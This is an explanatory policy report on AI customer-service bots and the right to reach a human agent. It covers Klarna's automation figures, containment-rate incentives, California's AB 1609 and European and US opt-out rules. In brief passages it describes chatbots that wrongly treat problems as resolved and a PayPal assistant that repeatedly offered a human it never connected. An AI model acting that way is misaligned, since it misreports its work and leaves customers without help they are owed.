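According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, customers whose problem the assistant can't resolve can ask for a human agent or request a callback through the website. Specialist teams handle serious complaints, and agents can write off a vulnerable customer's debt when the circumstances justify it, so at least some of them have the authority to change an outcome. The figures Klarna gave Kantrowitz don't cover how long people waited for an agent or how often the agent changed the outcome.

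### How much of the work the AI took over

Klarna's comparison with full-time agents is hard to interpret. If 700 people had handled the first month's 2.3 million conversations, each would have had about 3,300. At 11 minutes per conversation, that would take each person 600 hours, but a full-time month has only about 160. The agents must therefore have handled about four chats at once, and the 11 minutes must be the customer's time rather than the agent's.

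In 2025, Siemiatkowski equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with the work of 800 people, or about 1,600 errands per person. An errand may include several conversations, the work may have become harder, or Klarna may have changed its method. The increase from 700 to 800 people is therefore weak evidence that the AI improved, though the AI's ability to explain refusals suggests that it did.

The share of chats also overstates the share of the work. If the "few thousand" outsourced agents were 2,000 full-time staff, the AI was doing the work of 800 people out of 2,800, or 29%. The estimate is rough because the human agents also answered phones and some may have worked part-time. But it fits the pattern at HMRC, where advisers answered far fewer calls but spent nearly as much time on them.

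Klarna's customer service and operations costs were already falling before it launched its AI assistant in 2024. Fintech Takes, a newsletter that analysed the company's share prospectus, reports that they fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. That is a drop of 16% in the year before the launch and 15% in the launch year. AI may have kept the savings going after the easier cuts ran out, but the totals are not enough to establish this.

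CX Dive reports that Klarna's customer service cost per transaction fell by 40%, from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025. This comparison starts a year before the AI assistant launched, so it includes savings from other causes.

Klarna had unusually easy savings to make. *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski admitted the company had not been particularly good at automated phone menus and help pages. Customers often contacted Klarna to ask whether they had paid. A clear account page could have answered many of these questions without generative AI, so a company that already has one would probably save less by copying Klarna.

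Siemiatkowski's admission about quality seems to contradict Klarna's figures. In the same month, the company reported that customer satisfaction had held steady since the assistant's launch. It told Kantrowitz that the AI scored as well as human agents and led to 25% fewer repeat inquiries. Klarna had published nearly identical comparisons at the 2024 launch, so these may not have been new measurements.

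Both statements could still be true. The AI answers mostly simple questions, and Siemiatkowski says it often does better than people on these. Skilled human agents get higher scores on complex problems. When most questions are simple, the average score can stay steady while service gets worse for the minority of customers with difficult ones. Human agents may also have contributed to the lower quality, since Siemiatkowski described outsourced agents in general as having limited product knowledge and following "rigid templates".

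### Why a bot that fails customers can look successful

A company can raise its containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach staff, by making its staff harder to reach. Suppose an online shop's bot receives 1,000 contacts a week, solves 700 and passes the other 300 to staff, for a containment rate of 70%. The shop then hides the option to speak to a human behind several menus. The bot still solves 700, but only 100 customers reach a human and 200 give up. Containment rises to 90%, and staff handle two-thirds fewer contacts.

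If a human contact costs $6, the shop saves $1,200 a week. If half of those who gave up were owed a $30 refund, it also keeps $3,000 it owes them. This can happen without anyone intending it. A manager with a containment target might test two versions of the menu and choose the one with the better score. CX Today warns that such targets can make bots less likely to pass people to staff, and that customers may come back with the same problem or leave with it unsolved.

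To tell the two versions apart, the shop has to look at what happens after the conversation ends:

- **Repeat contacts** show whether the same person returns within, say, a week. The shop has to count every channel, because someone who gives up on the chat may phone or email.
- **Complaints** reveal more serious failures, especially when they go to an outside body that the shop doesn't control.
- **Refunds** are informative when compared with returned goods. If customers send back as many items as before but receive fewer refunds, some are probably not getting their money.
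- **Chargebacks**, in which a customer's bank reverses a card payment, tend to rise when people can't get a refund from the seller.

None of these measures counts customers who give up for good. Repeat contacts can fall because customers have learned that asking again is pointless. To find these customers, the shop would have to contact a random sample of people whose conversations ended with the bot, ask what they wanted, and check their accounts to see whether they got it.

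Klarna's annual report describes surveys after phone and chat support that ask whether the problem was resolved and how satisfied the customer was. The resolution question is more useful here, though people who left in frustration may not answer. Klarna also lets customers give feedback by talking to an AI modelled on Siemiatkowski, which it calls the AI CEO Hotline. This may help the company spot common faults, but it isn't a human fallback channel.

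The way vendors charge for AI agents can strengthen the incentive. If a vendor earns $1 for every contact its software resolves, and a contact counts as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for a human, the vendor earns $1 from each customer who gives up. In the example above, hiding the human option would raise the vendor's weekly income from $700 to $900.

Zendesk, a large supplier of customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This is fairer to buyers, who no longer pay for both the AI and the employee who takes over. But the vendor earns nothing when the software correctly hands a customer to a person. A flat fee per conversation would remove that problem, though the vendor would earn as much from a bad answer as from a good one. A better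 contract might have the buyer pay in full only if the customer doesn't return with the same problem within a week, and pay a smaller amount for a handover that includes a useful summary for the agent.

### Results at other companies

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision much more clearly than Klarna did. In July 2025, it announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff's union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August, the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts, admitting it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant.

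The number of jobs was tiny for a bank of that size, but the bank's mistake resembles that of HMRC, which planned staff cuts around a fall in demand that had not yet happened. The bank's employees could see the queue and their union could challenge the official account of it, but customers who waited longer would have had no way of knowing why.

Salesforce is a better example of a company that automated without a reported loss of quality, since its satisfaction scores held steady as AI agents took over most inquiries. But Salesforce sells the software it uses, so these results also serve as advertising. And as at Klarna, average scores could hold steady even if service got worse for people with difficult problems.

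The cosmetics company L'Oréal has used AI to help its human advisers work faster. To send a customer a discount code, advisers used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes, and now they just type a request, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). If the 64% cut in service time applied to all of an adviser's work, the same team could handle up to 2.8 times as many cases. This may be a safer way for a human fallback channel to save money than raising the containment rate, because the customer still reaches a person. But the savings would disappear if L'Oréal cut its team by the same proportion and the software then failed.

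Customers' accounts are more mixed than most company figures. In Gartner's 2026 survey, only half of customers found companies easier to deal with when those companies used generative AI. Gartner sells customer service advice, so it benefits when companies worry about getting service wrong, while companies that report steady satisfaction benefit when their service looks good. An independent trial could settle much of the disagreement by randomly giving some customers an easy route to a human and others a difficult one, then checking a month later whose problems had been solved.

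### When competition protects the human channel

Siemiatkowski makes a commercial case for human service. He thinks it is critical for Klarna's brand that customers know there will "always be a human" if they want one. If most customers want this assurance, companies that make their staff hard to reach should lose business to companies that don't, and no law would be needed to require human service.

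The argument depends on how much profit a customer brings in. A company that considers only its profits will pay for a human contact if the contact costs less than the profit the company would lose if the customer left, multiplied by the chance that a neglected customer leaves. Suppose that a human contact costs $6 and that one in ten customers who can't reach a human will leave. If a customer brings in $500 of profit a year, refusing the contact costs the company an average of $50 in the first year, far more than the $6 it saves.

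Most of Klarna's customers bring in far less. Its net operating income in 2025 was 28.1 billion kronor, or about $24 for each of its 118 million active consumers. On the same assumptions, refusing a customer human contact would cost Klarna about $2.40 a year. The contact would pay for itself only if the customer would otherwise have stayed for at least two and a half years, and probably longer, since most of that income isn't profit. Damage to Klarna's reputation would add to this cost, but one person's unresolved problem rarely becomes public.

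Klarna's business customers are in a stronger position, because a large retailer can take its business elsewhere and Klarna would notice the loss. Siemiatkowski told the workplace publication Charter that a large share of Klarna's employees work with partners such as Macy's, Sephora and Nike, and that AI would not affect the jobs of those who manage these relationships.

Competition works less well once a customer is in a dispute. A shopper can choose another way to pay next time, but someone who already owes Klarna money can't take a dispute over a late fee to a competitor. According to Fintech Takes, consumer service revenue, which is mainly late-payment reminder fees, made up 16% of Klarna's transaction and service revenue in 2024, up from 12% in 2022. That was roughly $340 million, considerably more than Klarna spent on customer service and operations that year. Klarna therefore has a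 financial interest in how easily people can dispute a fee, though this doesn't show that it makes disputes difficult.

Small claims are a problem even when customers can easily switch companies. Few people will spend an hour getting back $7, and a company knows this when it decides how many agents to employ. If 100,000 customers each lose $7, the company gains $700,000. Banks, insurers and phone companies can also keep dissatisfied customers because contracts are long or switching is difficult. People who depend on a benefit office or a tax authority have no competitor to switch to.

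Siemiatkowski also expects human service to become something special. *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that he called it "a VIP thing" in June 2025 and compared it to hand-stitched clothing, which people pay more for. In February 2026, he told Charter that human support would be "like the VIP treatment".

A company could follow both of his principles by giving everyone access to a human and its best customers a faster or more knowledgeable one. Other customers would still have a usable channel if the basic service had enough staff. But a company that can charge for good human service has less reason to improve the free version, because long waits make the premium version attractive. Frontier Airlines goes further by charging $35 to book through an agent, so customers pay to talk to a person at all. Such a charge may be reasonable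 for someone who simply prefers to book by phone, but it would be unfair to someone who calls because the airline's software made a mistake.

Klarna's plans for its premium service rely on its own customers. It invites its most enthusiastic users to work from home for a few hours at a time, and Siemiatkowski says satisfaction has gone "through the roof", according to *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026). A large pool of part-time agents could solve some of the staffing problems in the worked example, because Klarna could bring in more people when the AI fails without paying them to sit idle the rest of the time. These agents also know the product as customers.

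It is less clear what these agents can do about a difficult case. Someone who works three hours a week will see few disputed debts, and Klarna would have to give them access to other customers' financial records before they could investigate one. If agents can only explain a decision and pass the case on, the customer talks to a person but still has to wait for someone else to review it. The satisfaction scores may also reflect which customers and questions these agents get.

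Competition therefore gives companies the least reason to employ human agents for customers who have small disputes or can't realistically leave. California's fifteen-minute rule, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large companies to offer those customers a human agent too.

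## California's fifteen-minute rule and its European counterparts

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, promising "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots" (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, the law requires large companies to try to connect customers with a human within fifteen minutes. But a company can offer an appointment instead, so it could comply without connecting anyone that quickly.

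### What the law requires

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It protects their customers whose account address is in California.

During business hours, a company must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent on every customer service channel. When someone asks, it must make a good faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. Pharmacies can instead return the call within one business hour. Once an agent has answered, the company must also try to keep any later wait below 15 minutes and the total wait below an hour, which limits how long a customer can spend being passed between departments.

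Companies that sell online and have a phone line must display the number clearly on their website. They may not present a chatbot as a human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Without this disclosure, a customer talking to a convincing synthetic voice might never think to ask for a human.

The law exempts credit reporting agencies, most communications by hospitals, lines used only by employees or other businesses, and phone and water services that comply with certain state utility rules. The fifteen-minute limit does not apply to email, web forms or voicemail. A company without a phone line does not have to open one if customers can promptly reach an agent another way.

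Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so a customer left on hold cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

### Fifteen minutes or the next business day

The law does not let the customer choose between a quick connection and an appointment. Someone who asks for help at three on a Friday afternoon could get an appointment for three on Monday, which is far too late if hackers are emptying the person's account.

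The bill's earlier April version let customers choose whether to speak to an agent as soon as feasible or later, and whether to communicate by text, email or phone, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026). The enacted law leaves out both choices.

Fifteen minutes is longer than many people say they would wait. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes a 2024 company survey of 594 consumers in which 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than use an AI assistant immediately. Of that group, only 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait 11 minutes or longer, so fewer than a quarter of all respondents would wait more than five minutes. People with an urgent problem may wait longer than respondents said they would, but a company that always answers after 14 minutes could comply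 with the law and still lose many of its callers.

### From a five-minute limit to a good faith effort

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democratic state assemblymember, introduced the bill in January 2026. In *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act* (2026), his office said the bill would require companies to provide a live representative within five minutes. The legislature changed it repeatedly before passing it in August.

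| | March version | April version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reach an agent | 5 minutes | Good faith effort within 15 minutes | Good faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Later waits | 5 minutes each, 10 in total | Good faith effort: 15 minutes each, one hour in total | Good faith effort: 15 minutes each, one hour in total |
| Complaint process for people who can't reach an agent | Required | Not required | Not required |
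| Estimate of the wait | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, after a pattern of violations | $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 for each later violation |

The most important concession came in April, when the time limits became "good faith" duties. The Assembly committee said this significantly reduced the burden on businesses. Under the enacted law, a company acts in good faith if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. To prove a violation, a prosecutor would therefore have to show that the company's plans were inadequate, even if 1,000 customers had waited for an hour.

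Prosecutors can still use the words "designed and intended" against a company that hired only enough staff for a forty-minute wait, because it could hardly claim to have designed its service around a fifteen-minute one. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2026) wanted to delete those words because courts would have to examine a company's intentions, but the legislature kept them.

Another April amendment made enforcement easier by allowing a penalty for a single violation. The March version had required a "pattern or practice" of violations. In a letter that month, CalChamber asked how many violations would make a pattern, and whether holding five customers a few seconds too long would be enough.

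But the law does not define a single violation, so it is unclear whether penalties apply to each call or customer or, as CalChamber wanted, only to systemic or repeated failures. If each of 1,000 late connections counts separately, the maximum penalty is almost $10 million. If they count together as one first violation, it is $5,000, or 0.001% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. An earlier version would have let the state's Attorney General write regulations that might have resolved this, but the legislature removed that power in June, so a court will probably have to decide.

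Several changes also reduced the information available to customers and prosecutors. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) pointed out that the March version did not require companies to record or report response times. Prosecutors would have had to rely on complaints without data to verify them. The legislature later removed the complaint process. In late June, it also dropped the requirement to give customers an estimated wait time, which they could have compared with the actual wait.

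The marked-up versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that the option to request a human had to be "clear and conspicuous" until the bill changed over the summer. The enacted law only requires it to be "simple", and a company complies if customers can use commonly understood commands, menu choices or spoken requests. A chatbot that responds to the word "agent" may be enough, even if nothing on the screen tells customers to type it. In the earlier example of the online shop that hid its human option, some of the 200 customers who gave up would still not know how to reach a person.

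Some amendments helped business, but another extended the bill to more companies. In April, it applied only to large companies that offered customers a chatbot. By June, it applied to large companies whether or not they used one, so a company cannot avoid the law by replacing its chatbot with a conventional phone menu.

These changes make the law better at preventing companies from blocking access to a human agent than at preventing long waits. Companies must provide a way to request an agent, display an existing phone number and identify chatbots, and a good faith effort to do so is not enough. A prosecutor could test the first duty in a few minutes by opening a company's chat window and asking for a human.

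### The unions' case

The Communications Workers of America's District 9, a union whose members include customer service staff, sponsored the bill. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the union said that AI tools trap people in repetitive loops and that this can affect their health and employment. Other unions gave the example of someone unable to reach a pharmacist.

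The unions also wanted to protect jobs. Their interest in a law that makes companies employ their members does not make their account of chatbots wrong. However, the law may not protect many Californian jobs, because it counts contractors as agents and does not require them to work in the state. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) could not establish how many of the customer service jobs at risk belonged to Californians.

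A bill proposed by two US senators would address the location of the work more directly. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would make call centre agents disclose where they are and whether they are AI, and customers could then ask for a transfer to a US call centre. That would do more for American workers than AB 1609 does, but a domestic agent may have no more authority to correct a mistake than a foreign one. In June 2026, the committee described federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

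### Whether companies would have to staff for the busiest hour

A coalition led by CalChamber that included banks, insurers and technology companies warned that without enough flexibility to offer callbacks and appointments, companies would have to staff for peak demand at all times. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, made a similar objection to the March version, arguing that fluctuations in demand are one of the main reasons for using chatbots.

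In the worked example's invented office, which has 14 staff, about one caller in 30 waits more than five minutes on an ordinary day, but only one in 850 waits more than fifteen. The office would need 18 staff to make waits of more than five minutes equally rare. The coalition therefore had good reason to object to the original five-minute limit, especially as a strict rule, but tripling it removed most of the extra staffing cost on ordinary days.

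If contacts rise by 20% on a busy day, one caller in 25 waits more than fifteen minutes. The appointment option helps on such days. If 80 people are still waiting at the end of an overloaded day, as in the worked example, and demand returns to normal the next day, staff have enough spare time to call them all back in about four hours.

A company can therefore spread a temporary peak over two days without breaking the rule. But appointments, like callbacks, don't fix a lasting shortage, so the law indirectly requires enough staff to handle average demand, although it sets no staffing level. This requirement is weaker if people who give up are never counted.

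The legislature also excused companies that cannot comply because of unforeseen circumstances beyond their control or emergencies, including "information technology or telecommunications outages". The coalition had asked for this. Some allowance is reasonable, but an AI outage is also when the most customers need a human. If a company has dismissed nearly all its agents, a prosecutor might argue that its staffing decision caused the long waits, not the outage, and the law does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

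The coalition's other main objection was that time limits would make agents hurry. CalChamber gave the example of an executor transferring a dead person's pension. The company has to verify the death, the caller's identity and their legal authority, and mistakes can lead to fraud. The enacted law limits how long the executor waits, not how long the conversation lasts, and an hour of total waiting allows more time for checks than the original ten minutes. Managers might still push agents to finish calls quickly to reach the next customer, but understaffing creates that pressure even without a legal limit, as US Social Security employees reported.

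Internet Works, a technology industry group, complained that the bill treated a free app like a paid subscription. The definition of services largely addresses this complaint, because it covers only paid services and excludes free versions. The group's warning that companies might replace helpful AI with help pages and forums is more speculative. The law still lets an AI try to solve a problem first, as long as customers can ask for a human.

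### What a 30% rise in human contacts would mean

Gartner has projected that laws giving customers a right to a human could increase the number of contacts people handle by up to 30%. In the invented office, a 30% increase would mean that staff handle 65 of every 1,000 contacts instead of 50, and the AI's share would fall only from 95% to 93.5%.

The increase would still overwhelm a team that did not prepare for it. In the worked example, the average wait with 14 staff would rise to 8.6 minutes, and one caller in five would wait more than 15 minutes. Adding three staff would bring the average back to about 39 seconds. The office would then employ 17 people, down from 110 before AI, so it would spend only a little of its savings from automation on complying with the law.

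No single percentage is likely to fit every company. A company that already connects everyone who asks may see hardly any change. The online shop that hid its human option would see human contacts triple if everyone who needed a person could reach one.

The law's value also depends on who the additional callers are, which a forecast of total volume doesn't show. If most could have got the right answer from the AI in seconds, the law wastes staff time and makes people with harder problems wait longer. If most would otherwise have given up on a refund, the law is serving its purpose.

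Companies can also reduce the extra work without blocking anyone. PYMNTS reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys, three large suppliers of customer service software, are building the handover to a human into their AI products. A good handover would shorten the contacts that reach staff.

### An agent who may not be able to help

CalChamber asked the legislature to clarify whether a company could connect a customer to any live representative or only to one qualified to resolve the issue. The enacted law defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service for the company. It does not require that person to have access to the customer's file, training in the relevant subject or authority to change a result, so the first person to answer probably satisfies the fifteen-minute rule.

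The rule could have helped someone like Amy Pollick, who accepted the PayPal assistant's offer of a human four times and never reached one. It would require a large company to connect a Californian customer who made that request. But if the agent could only confirm that hackers had emptied the account, the customer would reach a human and still not get the money back. The limits on later waits help if someone else at the company has the authority to return the money, but they don't require the company to give anyone that authority.

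California could have required companies to connect people within a fixed time to someone who can examine the problem and correct an error. This would come closer to what customers want when they ask for a human, but it would cost more than hiring people to answer the phone, because the staff would need training and access to records. Requiring companies to resolve every complaint in the customer's favour would be unreasonable, since some customers are wrong.

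The Reason Foundation proposed that the law instead judge companies by whether they resolve customers' problems, through either a person or software. This would reward AI that works. But a company that decides for itself what counts as resolved could include customers who gave up, so the standard would need independent checks, which are harder to organise than measuring waiting times.

AB 1609 does not require companies to record wait times, publish them or report them to a regulator. It also does not expressly stop companies from charging for human help, as Frontier Airlines does for bookings. The law covers only private businesses, so Californians will gain a right to request a human when disputing a large online purchase, but not when calling the state's unemployment office or tax authority.

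Enforcement also needs money, and the law came with no appropriation. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, California's Department of Justice would probably spend at least a few hundred thousand dollars a year if it hired staff to enforce the law, and probably nothing if it did not pursue cases. Prosecutors may well put serious fraud cases ahead of complaints about slow helplines.

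### Spain's three-minute target

Spain has a stricter target. Its Law 10/2025 on customer service covers large companies and suppliers of essential services such as water, energy and telecommunications. It requires them to answer 95% of calls within three minutes on average. They may not rely only on automated systems, and customers can ask for a person. The law came into force on 28 December 2025 and gave companies twelve months to adapt, so their deadline falls four days before AB 1609 takes effect.

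A percentage target suits a service with random demand because it allows some long waits but still requires good service on most calls. If the target means that 95% of callers must each wait less than three minutes, the invented office would narrowly miss it, because its 14 staff would answer about 94% of calls in time. A fifteenth would raise that to 97%.

The stricter target would also reveal problems sooner. If the AI in the example gets slightly worse and human contacts rise by 20%, 96% of callers still get through within fifteen minutes, but only 71% get through within three. A Californian regulator might see little reason to act on figures that a Spanish regulator would see as a clear failure.

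The effect of a waiting-time target depends on when the clock stops. If a voice bot's greeting counted as answering, a company could answer every call immediately while its customers waited an hour for a person. The target also doesn't measure whether that person can solve the problem. Spain's law partly addresses this by setting deadlines for responding to complaints and requiring companies to measure and audit the quality of their service. California doesn't require such an audit, which could give outsiders evidence about service quality before any lawsuit.

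### A human who explains a financial product

EU law gives people who buy financial services online or by phone a more limited right to human contact. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026, requires sellers to explain a contract well enough for the customer to judge whether it suits their needs and finances. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the customer can request and obtain human intervention before signing and, in justified cases, afterwards. The human representative must use the same language as the information given before the contract.

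Suppose a woman buying an investment product asks the bank's chatbot whether she can withdraw her money early, and the answer mentions a charge she does not understand. Under the directive, she can ask a person to explain it before she commits. That person has a clearer job than an agent under AB 1609, and the explanation can prevent a dispute later.

But the directive does not say how quickly the person must respond. A bank could delay until the customer gives up or signs without an explanation, unless national law or a regulator prevents it. The right also covers only help with understanding a contract. If software refused the woman a loan, she would have to use her rights concerning automated decisions instead.

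The EU may eventually create a broader right through the planned Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law for online services. When the European Commission reviewed that law, it asked whether customers dealing with bots should be able to reach a human on request. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to have to comply with such a right for several years.

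### Narrower rules in California and New York

California had already regulated one industry, food delivery. The bill, AB 578, became law on 6 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB578* (2025). The trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline describes its principle as "automation cannot be the only path" when a customer has a live dispute about money, service or responsibility.

A law for one industry can focus on that industry's most common problems, such as a missing meal or a late refund. It also avoids the argument about whether the same rule can work for an airline, a bank and an online game. But it doesn't protect someone with an identical dispute over a different kind of delivery.

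If the right depends on a dispute, someone also has to decide whether the software has failed. CalChamber wanted AB 1609 to apply only if the chatbot was "unable to address the customer's concerns". That would send fewer simple questions to staff, but a chatbot that wrongly treated a question as answered could keep the customer from reaching a person. The legislature instead let the customer decide by asking for an agent.

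New York City has proposed rules of its own. Brinsa (2026), a consultant who writes about chatbot failures, presents them in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* as an attempt to treat unhelpful automated service as a form of deception. He also argues that a customer seeking a refund needs someone who can approve it. Rules based on deception could reach companies that answer every request without helping. They may be harder to enforce than a time limit, because officials would have to judge the quality of the service.

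### How to find out whether AB 1609 works

No data on the effects of AB 1609 will exist until after it takes effect in January 2027. Because the law defines customers as people with account addresses in California, researchers could compare their wait times with those of the same companies' customers in other states, before and after that date. If waits fell by ten minutes in California and by two elsewhere, the law would probably account for about eight minutes of the drop.

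Some companies may decide that running two systems is too much trouble and give everyone the same service. The comparison would then miss much of the benefit. Researchers could instead compare companies just above the $500 million threshold with similar ones just below it, though there may be too few such companies for a precise answer.

Companies would need to report how long a customer waits between first asking for a human and starting the conversation. That should include the wait for an appointment, unlike the US Social Security Administration's average, which counts the wait for some callbacks as zero. They should also report how many people asked for a human and never reached one, and how many appointments the company missed.

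The law does not require companies to publish any of this, so a consumer group could start with test contacts. With 400 randomly timed requests to one company, it could estimate the share connected within fifteen minutes, give or take about five percentage points. Testers should sometimes ask for a human in ordinary words instead of using the exact command, to check whether the option is really simple.

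Test contacts can measure access, but testers usually don't have a stopped payment or a disputed bill for the agent to correct. To learn whether agents solve such problems, researchers would have to follow up with real customers, as in the example of the online shop. If many more customers reached an agent but just as many came back with the same complaint, the companies would have hired people to answer the phone without giving them the authority to solve customers' problems.

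## Rights to opt out of automated decisions in the United States

AB 1609 lets a customer switch from a chatbot to a human mid-conversation, while an opt-out applies before a machine has decided anything. Starting 1 January 2027, when AB 1609 takes effect, California will also require many businesses to offer an opt-out or a human appeal. Colorado has chosen human review after a refusal. Neither state has results yet, but passengers at American airports can already decline automated face scans, and their experience shows how an opt-out works in practice.

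### The White House standard

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, recommends that people get a brief, clear notice that they can choose a human, and that they be no worse off for doing so. It also recommends that organisations put more staff behind the human alternative where a system could do more harm, and maintain that alternative for as long as they use the system. An office that followed this advice could not close its manual process just because few people used it. It would also have to publish figures on who chose a human and how much extra trouble the choice caused them.

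The Blueprint is only archived advice, but some of the practices it praised are required by law. In 2022, at least 24 states required a way for voters to correct a mail-in ballot if software had wrongly flagged their signature. Those laws help voters after an error but do not let them opt out of the software check beforehand.

### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California's regulations cover significant decisions about employment, finance, housing and education, according to the National Law Review. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, says they also cover healthcare. Before using automated technology for such a decision, a business must explain how the system works, what personal information it uses and what happens if someone opts out. It must also put a separate opt-out link on its website. The regulations took effect in January 2026, but these duties start a year later.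 They apply only to businesses, so they would not help someone whose unemployment benefit has stopped.

California's rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that substantially helped a human to decide. Under that draft, a lender whose clerk relied mainly on a credit score could have had to offer an opt-out.

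Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits* explains that the final version excludes decisions with "human involvement". To count as such involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A doctor who signed refusals without opening the files, as ProPublica reported of Cigna's medical directors, would not qualify. However, like the state laws on insurance refusals, the regulations set no minimum time per case.

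According to Lowenstein Sandler, a business whose system falls under the rules does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. Secure Privacy stresses that this reviewer needs real authority to override the system.

Most businesses will probably prefer appeals to opt-outs because appeals cost less. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and refuses 20,000. If 2% of applicants opt out and each manual decision takes an hour, staff need 2,000 hours. If instead 2% of the refused applicants appeal and each review takes half an hour, staff need 200 hours.

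Appeals may suit most applicants too, since they can see the automated decision first and contest it only if it goes against them. The exception mainly hurts people who don't want a machine to process their data at all and people who can't wait for a correction.

### Colorado's weaker right to human review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

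Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required appeals of adverse decisions to allow human review if technically feasible. Under its replacement, people can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only to the extent commercially reasonable, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Having a person read a file is nearly always technically feasible, but it may not be commercially reasonable once a company has dismissed everyone who knew how to judge one. Colorado's wording therefore raises the same problem as the contract exception in Article 22 of the GDPR, because a company could cite its own automation as the reason it can't offer human review. The state could reply that the company chose its staffing level, but the outcome would depend on how a court interpreted "reasonable".

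Colorado's law reaches further than California's in one respect, because it applies whenever an automated tool materially influences a decision, even if a person makes the final choice. A business therefore can't avoid the law just by adding a qualified reviewer. Proskauer reports that the business must give people a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision, and that people can ask it to correct inaccurate data. A correction may be more useful than a review to someone refused a loan because of another person's debt. But the new law drops the duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, according to Ropes & Gray (2026).

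Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, a business gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless it acted knowingly or repeatedly.

Enforcement may also start late. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in court, and LawFuel describes an order that suspends enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until the state finishes writing its detailed rules. The law could therefore apply to businesses from January before anyone can enforce it.

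### Declining a face scan at the airport

At many American airport checkpoints, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) photographs each passenger and uses software to compare the picture with the one on their ID. By May 2025, the agency had more than 2,100 devices for this at over 250 airports. Passengers who decline should have an officer check their ID by eye. TSA promises in its policy that this takes no longer and that they keep their place in the queue.

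*Comply to Fly?* (Buolamwini, Raman and Dean, 2025), a report for the Algorithmic Justice League, compared that policy with passengers' accounts of their experiences. The group, which campaigns against harms from AI, received 864 survey responses and analysed the 420 that concerned TSA checkpoints between March 2024 and June 2025, after the scans had become fully operational. The responses covered 91 airports.

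Of the respondents, 55.5% had not seen a sign about opting out, and 74% said they had received no clear information about the scans. Only four said an officer had asked for their consent. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 weren't sure.

Another 174 did not ask, but few of them had simply decided to accept the scan:

| Reason for not asking to opt out | Respondents |
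|---|---|
| Did not know it was possible | 83 |
| Officer scanned them before they could ask | 48 |
| Felt uncomfortable or feared the consequences | 35 |
| Just answered "no" | 8 |

Officers' behaviour varied widely. One passenger who asked to opt out at Las Vegas airport in March 2025 was told, "That's fine, you just have to tell me." That month at the same airport, another officer closed her lane, left a passenger waiting for five minutes and spent five more studying the documents. She then advised the passenger to allow the photo next time. Twenty-three respondents said officers gave them false information, including that the scan was mandatory. Of the 192 who described how officers had treated them, 130 reported negative treatment and 64 reported respect, with two reporting both.

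These respondents were not a random sample. The Algorithmic Justice League, which wants TSA to stop using the scans, promoted the survey through its website, newsletters and social media as part of a campaign that also told passengers they could opt out. People with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond, so the survey may exaggerate how often officers are rude. It may also understate how many passengers are unaware of the opt-out, since the campaign reached people who had more reason than most to know about it.

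The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, raised similar concerns in a staff report in May 2025. It recommended that the scans remain voluntary and said passengers needed a "meaningful opportunity" to decline, according to Biometric Update. An officer had wrongly told US Senator Jeff Merkley that opting out would cause delays.

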